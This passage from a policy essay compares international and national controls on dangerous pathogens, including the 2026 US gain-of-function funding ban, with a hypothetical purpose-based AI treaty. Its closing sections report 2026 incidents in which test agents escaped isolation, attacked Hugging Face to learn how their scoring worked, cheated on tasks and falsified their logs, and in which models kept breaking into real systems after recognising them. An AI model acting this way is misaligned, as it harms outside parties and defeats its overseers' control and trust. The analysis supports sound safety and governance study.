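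The system has also missed honest mistakes. The forgotten smallpox vials found near Washington in 2014 had been outside both repositories for decades.

According to a WHO report, a group of the organization's advisers concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased, because synthetic DNA would make the virus easier and cheaper to recreate. They thought this might be possible even in small laboratories with poor safety. The advisers wanted countries to write WHO's recommendations on smallpox DNA into national law. The United States had already made it a serious crime in 2004 to make or possess the virus without permission.

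Two years later a Canadian team announced that it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, and WHO's rules on smallpox DNA did not forbid making it. Critics objected that the work would help others learn how to make smallpox. Even a very strict rule about one named virus may not cover research on its relatives.

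### Why eradication made this possible

Eradication removed most of the reasons for keeping the virus. Hospitals no longer had cases to diagnose, and public health laboratories had no outbreaks to trace, so more than 70 laboratories could give up their stocks without losing much useful work.

Eradicating smallpox also made a laboratory escape more dangerous. Countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease was gone, so most people alive today have no immunity to it. Before eradication, an escape in a country where smallpox was common would have added a few cases to thousands, but an escape now could bring back a disease that the world spent years getting rid of.

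WHO had also led the eradication campaign. It knew which laboratories held the virus, and both superpowers trusted it, so governments did not have to create a new institution to supervise the remaining stocks.

Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and buffalo and caused famines, followed a similar course. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011. Dozens of laboratories still had samples, so the two organisations asked governments to destroy them or move them to a few approved facilities. Laboratories need the organisations' approval before doing research with the virus. Britain's Pirbright Institute, which had one of the largest collections, destroyed its archive in 2019 after recording the samples' genetic information.

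Rinderpest does not infect people, so these controls were meant to prevent economic damage and hunger. They again rest mainly on resolutions and cooperation. They resemble the smallpox rules because in both cases the disease had gone and almost nobody still needed the virus.

### A cap on peaceful work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that international control does not depend on eradication. As under the BWC, whether a toxic substance is allowed depends on its purpose and on whether its type and quantity fit that purpose. But the convention also sets fixed limits for chemicals on a list called Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. Countries have made these chemicals as weapons, or they are similarly dangerous, and they have little or no peaceful use.

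A country may have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The treaty also limits where they can be produced.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | All four | Within the national limit of one tonne | Yes |
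| One other approved facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Further approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

Even the small-scale facility may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. A country can send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on to a third country.

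These limits apply whatever the purpose. A government that made two tonnes of sarin to test gas masks would break the treaty even if it could prove it had no other aim. Inspectors could detect the breach by measuring the quantity, without having to establish intent. The purpose test still applies below the limit, so making even one kilogram for an attack is also illegal.

Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1. The BWC also covers them because living organisms produce them. Governments have therefore already accepted numerical limits on peaceful work with two potential biological weapons.

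Copying the limits for viruses would be harder, partly because viruses reproduce. The exemption for ordinary laboratories would also be especially dangerous, because a small amount of a contagious virus can start a pandemic, while the same amount of nerve agent can kill people nearby. The limit on facilities is easier to adapt. Governments could agree to allow certain experiments only in a few laboratories that outsiders inspect, much as they do for smallpox.

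They would still have to specify which experiments they meant. Schedule 1 identifies chemicals by structure, and members can add to it, as they did in 2019 after an attack in Britain with a Novichok nerve agent. But an enhanced pathogen may not exist until the experiment succeeds, so nobody can list it beforehand.

### Why enhanced pathogens are different

Governments knew what they were controlling in all three cases, and they lost little by giving it up because hardly anyone needed smallpox, rinderpest or sarin for ordinary work. Most governments also agreed on the danger, and an international organisation could keep track of who held what.

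Enhanced pathogens lack nearly all of these advantages. Scientists can start from many different viruses, some of which hospitals and veterinary laboratories handle every day. H5N1 infects wild birds and farm animals on several continents, so no agreement could confine it to two laboratories. Experts disagree about how dangerous the experiments are, and some believe the research will help prevent a pandemic. No international organisation has a list of the laboratories that do this work.

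An agreement could control only enhanced viruses and exempt natural ones. That would spare most routine research, but regulators would need a definition based on what a virus can do, such as spread more easily or resist vaccines. They would also have to apply it before anyone knew an experiment's result. The United States tried to write such a definition in its policy of July 2026.

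## National oversight and the United States funding ban of 2026

The United States had been trying to control the same research through grants for twelve years before the July 2026 definition. A government can refuse to fund an experiment without showing that it breaches a treaty, and most of the American rules work this way. The rules began with the funding pause of October 2014, during the dispute over the H5N1 experiments.

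### From a pause to a ban

An informal NIH committee advised officials on which projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how some coronavirus work in Wuhan went ahead because it did not meet NIH's definition of gain-of-function research. Some of the hybrid viruses made in this work later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice carrying some human genes, though they were only distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19. The case showed that a rule based on expected results can miss experiments that turn out differently. NIH later said that EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan lab, did not report the result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

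In December 2017 the US health department replaced the pause with a review framework. A panel of officials had to examine any project likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic before the department funded it. They asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, much as Lipsitch and Galvani had wanted. But the panel saw only the projects that funding agencies sent to it. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments.

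The government announced a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It would have required special review for more studies, although an earlier proposal had gone further, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for the *New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky research.

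On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with "insufficient levels of oversight". He ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern and in countries with weak oversight. *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, explains that he also suspended domestic funding until a new policy was ready.

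NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June it told all grant holders to review their current projects and began suspending those that met the order's definition.

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the government had published nothing when the deadline passed in September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason that this was "very disappointing". The government finished the policy more than ten months late.

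### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier review rules. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To count as DGOF, research must meet two conditions. It must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", and it must be research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

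1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism
2. weakening people's or animals' immunity to the agent, or the protection a vaccine gives
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other interventions, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
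7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

A scientist who tries to make a flu virus more transmissible "seeks" the fourth outcome even if she fails, and one who unexpectedly produces such a virus "achieves" it. The 2025 order covered only these two kinds of research. The 2026 policy also covers research with a substantial risk of reaching an outcome, even if no one intends it.

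The relevant aim is the immediate aim of the experiment. The two H5N1 groups were seeking at least one of the seven outcomes, however peaceful their wider purpose. If reviewers thought the result could seriously harm society, as they very likely would for a deadly flu virus, the work could not receive federal money today.

The serious-harm condition has to exclude much ordinary science. The definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can cause disease in any living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. A laboratory that studies how bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic may well produce the third outcome. Whether the ban applies then depends on how bad the consequences could be. The government's examples of serious harm include an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system falters, and trade losses in an important farm product. Dangerous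 information can also count, so reviewers have to consider misuse of the results as well as accidents.

Earlier American rules relied partly on lists of agents, while the new definition relies on outcomes. The new definition is harder to apply than a list, because a scientist must predict whether experts will consider her experiment's consequences "significant".

### Potential DGOF research

The policy treats "potential DGOF research" separately. This is work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society. It can receive federal money only after an independent board has confirmed that it is not DGOF research.

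The government defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A project therefore needs no special review if a dangerous outcome is highly unlikely, needs the board's review if the chance is more than trivial, and cannot receive funding if the risk is substantial. The policy gives no figures for these levels, so reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether an experiment with a 10 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible virus needs the board's review or cannot be funded.

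Applicants for potential DGOF research must write a risk mitigation plan that includes changes to the experiment to ensure no DGOF research takes place. Stronger containment alone is not enough. The definition of the plan also rules out any plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research", although the policy elsewhere permits potential DGOF research after review. The drafters probably meant that scientists must remove the danger instead of accepting it.

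### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a flu scientist at an American university wants to know what would let a bird virus spread between mammals, so that surveillance teams can recognise the warning signs. Her first idea is to create a virus that can do this. Before applying for a grant, she must decide whether the work would be DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to her answer in writing. Because she wants to make the virus more transmissible, answering honestly will normally end her application, however safe her laboratory is.

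She now proposes instead to compare how well several natural bird viruses spread, without trying to alter them. Her colleagues think there is a more than trivial chance that a virus will still change during the study. She attests that this is potential DGOF research.

Her university must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five scientists with no stake in the work. She and the committee complete a first analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. A university official, the institutional contact for DGOF research, certifies that the application is truthful, and the official can face legal penalties if it is not.

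NIH likes the proposal and asks for a full assessment and the mitigation plan. She and the committee write both, and the plan might replace the most worrying virus with a milder one. NIH sends both to the independent review board, which serves the whole federal government and should normally answer within 90 days. The board recommends funding, and NIH makes the plan a condition of the grant. The university's committee must check at least once a year that she is following it.

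In the second year, one of the viruses seems to spread better than it did at the start. If the work may now meet the DGOF definition, she must stop immediately and tell NIH, the university's committee and its DGOF contact within 24 hours. She must do both even though she never wanted the result and the board had approved her plan. The policy does not specify what should happen to the virus in her freezer.

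If she keeps quiet, or fails to recognise what she has, she could lose her current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The government may also treat her violation as the university's. Grant holders must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly deceives the government to get money can owe three times the government's losses, plus fines.

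The procedure depends heavily on the scientist's first answer. If she had attested that her project was ordinary research, the board might never have seen it. Federal agencies must check every attestation on proposals they may fund, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. But NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year, and the policy sets no minimum number of audits.

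The board is also less independent than its name suggests, because it will include government officials and the agencies that fund the research will set it up. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which partly meets Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy. The report will leave out security secrets and confidential business information.

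### Where benefits still count

The ban takes into account the benefits of research as well as its hazards. In a footnote to the definition, the U.S. government notes that some research helps develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and tells reviewers to weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society. Two scientists who want to make the same virus could therefore receive different decisions if one needs it to test a vaccine and the other wants to study how it evolves.

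Unlike Article I as ordinarily read, the footnote requires reviewers to judge whether the purpose of the research is important enough to justify the danger. They will have to do so without an agreed way of measuring importance or danger, and the footnote does not explain how to weigh a vaccine against the risk of an outbreak.

An agency head can request an expedited review when the expected benefits exceed the risks and the research is either critical to national security or necessary to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency. The head must first consult the president's science and national security advisers. The board then has at most 30 days for the review, or less if the matter is urgent.

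It is unclear whether this provision only speeds up review or also allows exceptions to the ban. The board's ordinary task is to screen out DGOF research, and the policy does not expressly give it a different task in an emergency. But it would be strange to require proof that the benefits exceed the risks just to get a faster review. If agencies treat the provision as an exception, the national security ground is more worrying than the emergency ground. An emergency is public, so outsiders can judge whether the research fits it. Work like the Pentagon's plan to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax would probably count as critical to national security, and other governments might never learn what the board had decided.

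### Who can still do the research

A funding condition binds people who want the money. The policy applies in a weaker form to privately funded research at institutions that receive federal grants, and hardly at all to companies that receive none.

| DGOF research | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| With federal money, in the United States or abroad | Bans the funding |
| With private money, at an institution that receives federal life sciences funds | Requires a yearly report to the government and encourages the institution to stop the work |
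| With private money, at an institution without federal funds | Encourages similar oversight and warns that failure may affect future funding |
| Purely by computer | Does not ban it unless an entity of concern takes part |

Officials acknowledge this gap in the policy's first footnote, which states that stopping all DGOF research by American organisations would take "additional statutory action", meaning a law passed by Congress. A group of agencies is to study the options for privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists several things Congress could do, including limiting the research to laboratories that meet set standards. The three bills it cites would introduce independent federal review or ban federal funding of the work. A ban on federal funding would write part of the present policy into law, but it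 would not cover companies that use their own money.

Private laboratories do have to follow some American laws. The Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone who holds listed pathogens and toxins to register with the government, and to get approval for a few kinds of experiment on them. The 2026 policy leaves these rules in place. However, they depend mainly on the list, so a company that enhanced an unlisted virus could avoid them.

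The exemption for computational work lets scientists use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, but the policy applies if they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes this in discussing the administration's wider effort to use AI in science. The White House science office will convene agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. A design cannot infect anyone, which is a reason to treat it differently. But the government accepts elsewhere in the policy that information can be a hazard, and a federally funded scientist could give a finished design to a private laboratory that the ban does not cover.

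### The scientists' objections and the government's case

The American Society for Microbiology, a professional association, supports oversight of pathogen research but objects to this policy. Its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) criticizes the broad definitions and high penalties, and calls the boundary between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written". The society expects the policy to stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work, but he welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards.

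The society has an interest in the outcome, since its members do this research. Lipsitch does not share that interest and has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade. He thinks the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The wording is probably unclear, since both he and the society find it so despite disagreeing about the research.

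Unclear wording may discourage careful researchers more than careless ones. A careful university that fears losing all its grants will send doubtful projects to the board, or advise young scientists to study something else. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about preparedness. A careless scientist may interpret "substantial risk" in her own favor and attest that her work is ordinary.

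The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, defends the ban in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It describes the earlier rules as complex and subjective, and the new policy as "a single, clear standard" that holds scientists, universities and agencies to account. It says the ban covers research with the highest risks "without commensurate benefits" and does not prevent the development of essential medical products.

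In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026), the director of NIH, calls the ban the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The 2014 pause was temporary, and under the 2017 framework any project could go ahead if the reviewers and the funding agency were satisfied. Bhattacharya also wrote in a Voice of America editorial that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research greatly benefits society and that the new framework gives the closest scrutiny to work with extraordinary risks.

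The policy is simpler than its predecessors because it replaces several overlapping reviews with a single board and a single set of definitions, but that does not make its standard clear. The claim about benefits is also weaker than it sounds. The GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that research on modified pathogens had advanced knowledge of how they infect people, spread and cause disease. Such knowledge may not have been worth the risk in the H5N1 case, but the government has not shown that the same is true of all the research the definition might cover.

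Agencies could fix much of this by publishing worked examples of DGOF research, potential DGOF research and ordinary research, so that scientists could compare their own projects with them. How much risk to accept would still be an open question, but people would know what the government had decided.

### Has the government met its deadlines?

The policy gave funding agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review board. By 17 November they had to issue guidance to universities and other research institutions, and senior officials had to draw up a list of foreign entities of concern. By 16 January 2027, institutions must have their own committees and contacts, and agencies must publish any further guidance specific to their missions.

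By mid-November, no readily available public notice showed that the board, the guidance or the list existed. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described only the July policy in a newsletter dated 17 November. Officials may still have met the dates, because an agency can appoint a board before announcing it, and the policy requires publication of the list only "as appropriate".

The delay affects scientists whose work has already stopped. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, stated that projects flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until both the guidance and the review board were ready. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described them as paused in early September. Some of these projects may turn out to be permissible, but until someone can review them, the temporary suspension has the same effect on them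 as a ban.

NIH has meanwhile proposed new biosafety rules, which would apply to far more laboratories than the DGOF policy. Its current guidelines cover work with genetically modified material. The draft released on 19 August would extend the rules to natural pathogens and toxins at institutions with NIH support, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). These institutions would have to report every incident in high-containment laboratories, including possible exposures, and any release that could endanger the community. NIH's comparison of the old and new requirements (2026) also lists confirmed and suspected laboratory infections as reportable.

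NIH took comments until 19 October, so these rules are not final. In 2017, Ritterson and Casagrande identified a shortage of basic data about laboratory accidents, which the rules could help to address. With better records, the review board would have to guess less about how often precautions fail. The draft also does part of what Segal asked for, although requiring safer practice does not fund it.

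### Britain, the European Union and China

Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee in July 2024, before the ban, that the American system was arguably the most rigorous in the world and that other governments had learned from it (Wolinetz, 2024). Her claim is plausible for the review of federally funded experiments, but some other countries control private laboratories more directly.

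Britain's regulations on the contained use of genetically modified organisms apply to laboratories regardless of who funds them. A laboratory must assess the risk of its work with modified microorganisms and place it in one of four classes. It needs the government's consent before starting work in the two most dangerous classes, and breaking the rules is a criminal offence. European Union countries have similar laws because an EU directive requires the same four classes and prior consent for the highest ones.

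British regulators mainly ask whether the containment suits the danger, and do not normally require scientists to prove that their results will be valuable. An experiment like the ones on H5N1 could therefore get consent in Britain, if the laboratory were secure enough, but be ineligible for federal money in the United States. But a private company that wanted to enhance an unlisted virus would need consent in Britain and might not need anyone's permission in the United States.

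Containment rules also fail at times, even at licensed sites. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which does not threaten people, escaped from a licensed site at Pirbright, in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought it had probably got out through leaking drains.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids biotechnology research that endangers public health and divides research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must assess the dangers, prepare for emergencies and either get approval or register the project. The law covers privately as well as publicly funded research, so on paper it is closer to a hazard test than the American policy.

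It is much harder to tell how Chinese officials apply the law. They could read "endangers public health" narrowly or broadly, depending on who decides. WHO's advisers could not get the information they wanted about laboratory safety in Wuhan, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether officials have refused a dangerous project since the law took effect.

The American government tries to influence research abroad through its grants. Under the 2026 policy, it will not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, even harmless work on soil bacteria. The White House gave China and Iran as examples of such countries in 2025. A laboratory in any other foreign country can receive federal money only if the funding agency is satisfied with its safety and oversight. HHS, the health department, has also urged other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research.

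There is a good argument for refusing to pay for work that American officials cannot inspect. But a grant gives the funder the right to ask questions and set conditions. If a laboratory in a listed country replaces American money with funding from its own government, it can continue the same experiments, and the United States will know less about them.

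## What a ban based on purpose would miss in AI development

Negotiators who wanted an AI treaty could borrow the American funding ban's test of outcomes or the BWC's test of purpose. If they copied Article I as closely as the subject allows, the result might read:

> Each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire or retain AI systems of types that have no justification for protective, commercial or other peaceful purposes.

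This imaginary clause mentions commerce because most AI models are products. It leaves out quantities because a quantity of software is hard to define. A "type" would have to mean a kind of model with particular abilities. As under Article IV, each government would have to enforce the ban on its own companies and universities.

### Three models under the clause

If a military agency trained a model solely to shut down hospitals and power stations in other countries, the clause would ban it, even if the agency never used it. But the agency might claim that the model is protective because it helps test the country's own defences. Other governments would then have the same difficulty as with the laboratory at Sergiyev Posad, since finding weaknesses takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair them or attack them.

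Governments might not accept even this part of the clause, because "peaceful purposes", read literally, would also rule out AI that guides missiles. The BWC was easier to agree on partly because the United States had already renounced biological weapons, but no major military power has offered to give up AI.

In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic had built Claude as a general-purpose commercial assistant, so the clause would not have stopped it from developing or selling the model.

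Like Article I, the clause does not list use among the banned acts, so the hackers might not have breached it either. The omission matters more for AI than for germs, because people can use a model over the internet without having a copy. Someone who downloaded a published model and retrained it for attacks would have developed a system with no peaceful purpose, so the clause would apply to that person. Most other misuse would be left to criminal law and the company's own safeguards.

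In the last case, a company builds a model for business or safety research, nobody misuses it, and the model causes harm by its own actions. The clause permits this model because its developers had a peaceful purpose and the model suited that purpose. The clause would permit it even if the harm were catastrophic, or if the developers had known beforehand that the harm was possible.

| Model | Developer's purpose | Under the clause | Other rules that might apply |
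|---|---|---|---|
| Built to attack hospitals and power stations | Hostile | Banned | The laws of war |
| Sold to the public and misused by strangers | Peaceful | Permitted | Criminal law, company safeguards |
| Built for business or safety research, harmful by its own actions | Peaceful | Permitted | Safety and liability laws, where they exist |

### From the BWC to AI

The reasoning behind the last row has four premises:

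1. Article I of the BWC permits an agent that a genuine peaceful purpose requires, however much harm an accident could do.
2. An AI clause modelled on Article I would apply the same test.
3. Companies build frontier AI for genuine peaceful purposes that require such models.
4. Some of these models could do catastrophic harm that nobody intends.

If all four are true, the clause would permit some models that could cause a catastrophe.

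Raxter and others would dispute the ordinary reading of Article I, though it is the better one. Negotiators who wanted a different rule for AI could state it explicitly instead of relying on later lawyers to find it in the word "justification".

The claim that AI companies have peaceful purposes is mostly sound. Some also sell to armed forces, but their models still have peaceful uses. A critic could say that no business needs models as powerful as the largest, just as no cattle farm needs tonnes of anthrax. The companies could answer that customers pay for more capable models and that scientists use them.

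A purpose test permits honest accidents in any technology, so the argument depends less on AI resembling pathogens than it might seem to. The comparison with biology matters more for judging how much harm the clause would leave uncovered and whether remedies that work for pathogens would work for software. The claim about catastrophic harm is therefore the most disputed of the four, and the best recent evidence on it comes from tests that went wrong in 2026.

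### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in customers' versions because they would have hidden what the models could do. The model mainly responsible for the incident that followed was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

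The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with one another and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

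The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Many agents had already got the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

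According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face said in its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no tampering with its public models and data but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

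OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked some of the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests. It detected the wider problem on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

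People who studied the incident differ on how alarming it was. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Both can be true, since an agent can do harm without intending to. OpenAI also reports that some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

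METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They said their report notes any important removals. They also had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records.

The incident was only partly a loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but the company began shutting down the tests once it noticed. It had not stopped them during the previous eleven days because the people in charge did not understand what was happening. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models' present abilities make loss of control possible.

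### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the tests were meant to measure the models' abilities so that Anthropic could design safeguards. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

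Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems. The model had considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but talked itself out of the idea.
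- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. "Operational failure" fairly describes how the incidents began, because the models had false information about where they were. It fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model continued after working out the truth, although in two of its runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths, whatever it believed.

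None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The companies' reports describe stolen credentials, exposed data and disrupted systems, and mention no deaths, injuries or physical damage. The incidents show that AI models can harm outsiders in ways their developers did not intend, but not how likely a much larger disaster is.

The imaginary clause would have permitted all the models and tests involved. Both companies wanted to measure a dangerous ability in order to guard against it, which is close to the reason the flu researchers gave for their ferret experiments. A critic could follow the whaling judgment and ask whether the companies could have learned as much with safer methods. With better isolation, they almost certainly could have. But careless isolation is a fault in how the companies ran the tests, and it does not make their stated purpose false.

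### Where the comparison with pathogens holds

The people who build and test frontier models mostly have peaceful aims, as the flu researchers did. Their mistakes can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's tests, and the organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Containment failed in ways that biosafety officers would recognise. OpenAI had tested its barrier, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. Anthropic and Irregular thought their barrier was closed when it was open, much as staff at American laboratories shipped live anthrax believing it was dead.

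Several precautions can also fail together, which Fouchier's calculation did not account for. In the July attack, the agents used a single shared service both to communicate and to reach the internet, so one weakness caused two precautions to fail. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI calls for security controls that are "independent of one another".

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Biological laboratories cannot guarantee perfect containment either, but their biosafety officers have decades of infection records, however incomplete, while AI companies have only begun to publish records of their own incidents.

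### Where it breaks down

A virus may escape through an accident such as a torn glove, but it does not look for a way out. OpenAI's agents kept looking for a way past the barriers, and when the company blocked some routes and restarted the tests, agents found others. An estimate of how often containment fails by chance would therefore understate the danger from a capable agent with a reason to get out.

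Agents can also interfere with the evidence, whereas a germ that causes a laboratory infection cannot alter the laboratory's records, however poor they may be. METR found that agents had studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained some small-scale falsification.

On the other hand, developers can make a model safer by training and instructing it, whereas nobody can instruct a flu virus. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. The measurement is the company's own and covers only one kind of behaviour.

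An AI model could also have goals of its own, which complicates the word "purpose". Article I concerns the purpose of whoever holds the biological agent, and the imaginary clause concerns the developer's. If a model built for office work came to pursue a harmful objective that nobody had given it, the developer's purpose would still be peaceful, so the clause would not cover the case. The BWC's drafters had no reason to consider this problem.

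AI models also have many more uses than pathogens do. A laboratory can justify a dangerous strain only by a fairly narrow range of work, such as vaccines or diagnosis, while a company can cite translation, programming, medical research and thousands of other uses for a single model. Almost any type of frontier model would have a peaceful justification, so a purpose test would exclude even less in AI than in biology.

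Another difficulty is that anyone with a model's file can copy it perfectly, so a government that promised to destroy a banned model could keep a copy on a small device. Germs multiply too, but they need suitable conditions to grow and stay alive. Software is easier to contain in one respect, because the largest models need expensive computers to run, while a contagious virus spreads from person to person without help. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out of the test environment.

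AI has no obvious equivalent to quantity as a sign of purpose. Tonnes of anthrax suggest a weapons programme, but an AI company may run huge numbers of copies of a model at once because it has many customers. Numbers can still add to the danger. METR concluded that the agents had achieved things together that none of them could have done alone. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for an ordinary round of testing, so an inspector could not have learned the company's purpose by counting them. Negotiators could instead limit a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, but those limits would be based on how dangerous the model was rather than on whether its purpose was peaceful.

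### Research exemptions in existing AI law

The European Union has largely exempted AI research from its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 2(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This purpose test is strict, because a model that also has a commercial use does not qualify.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, including work by commercial developers. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the opening words of this exemption unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Lawmakers wanted the exemption to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to the Act's introductory text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's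 *Recital 25*.

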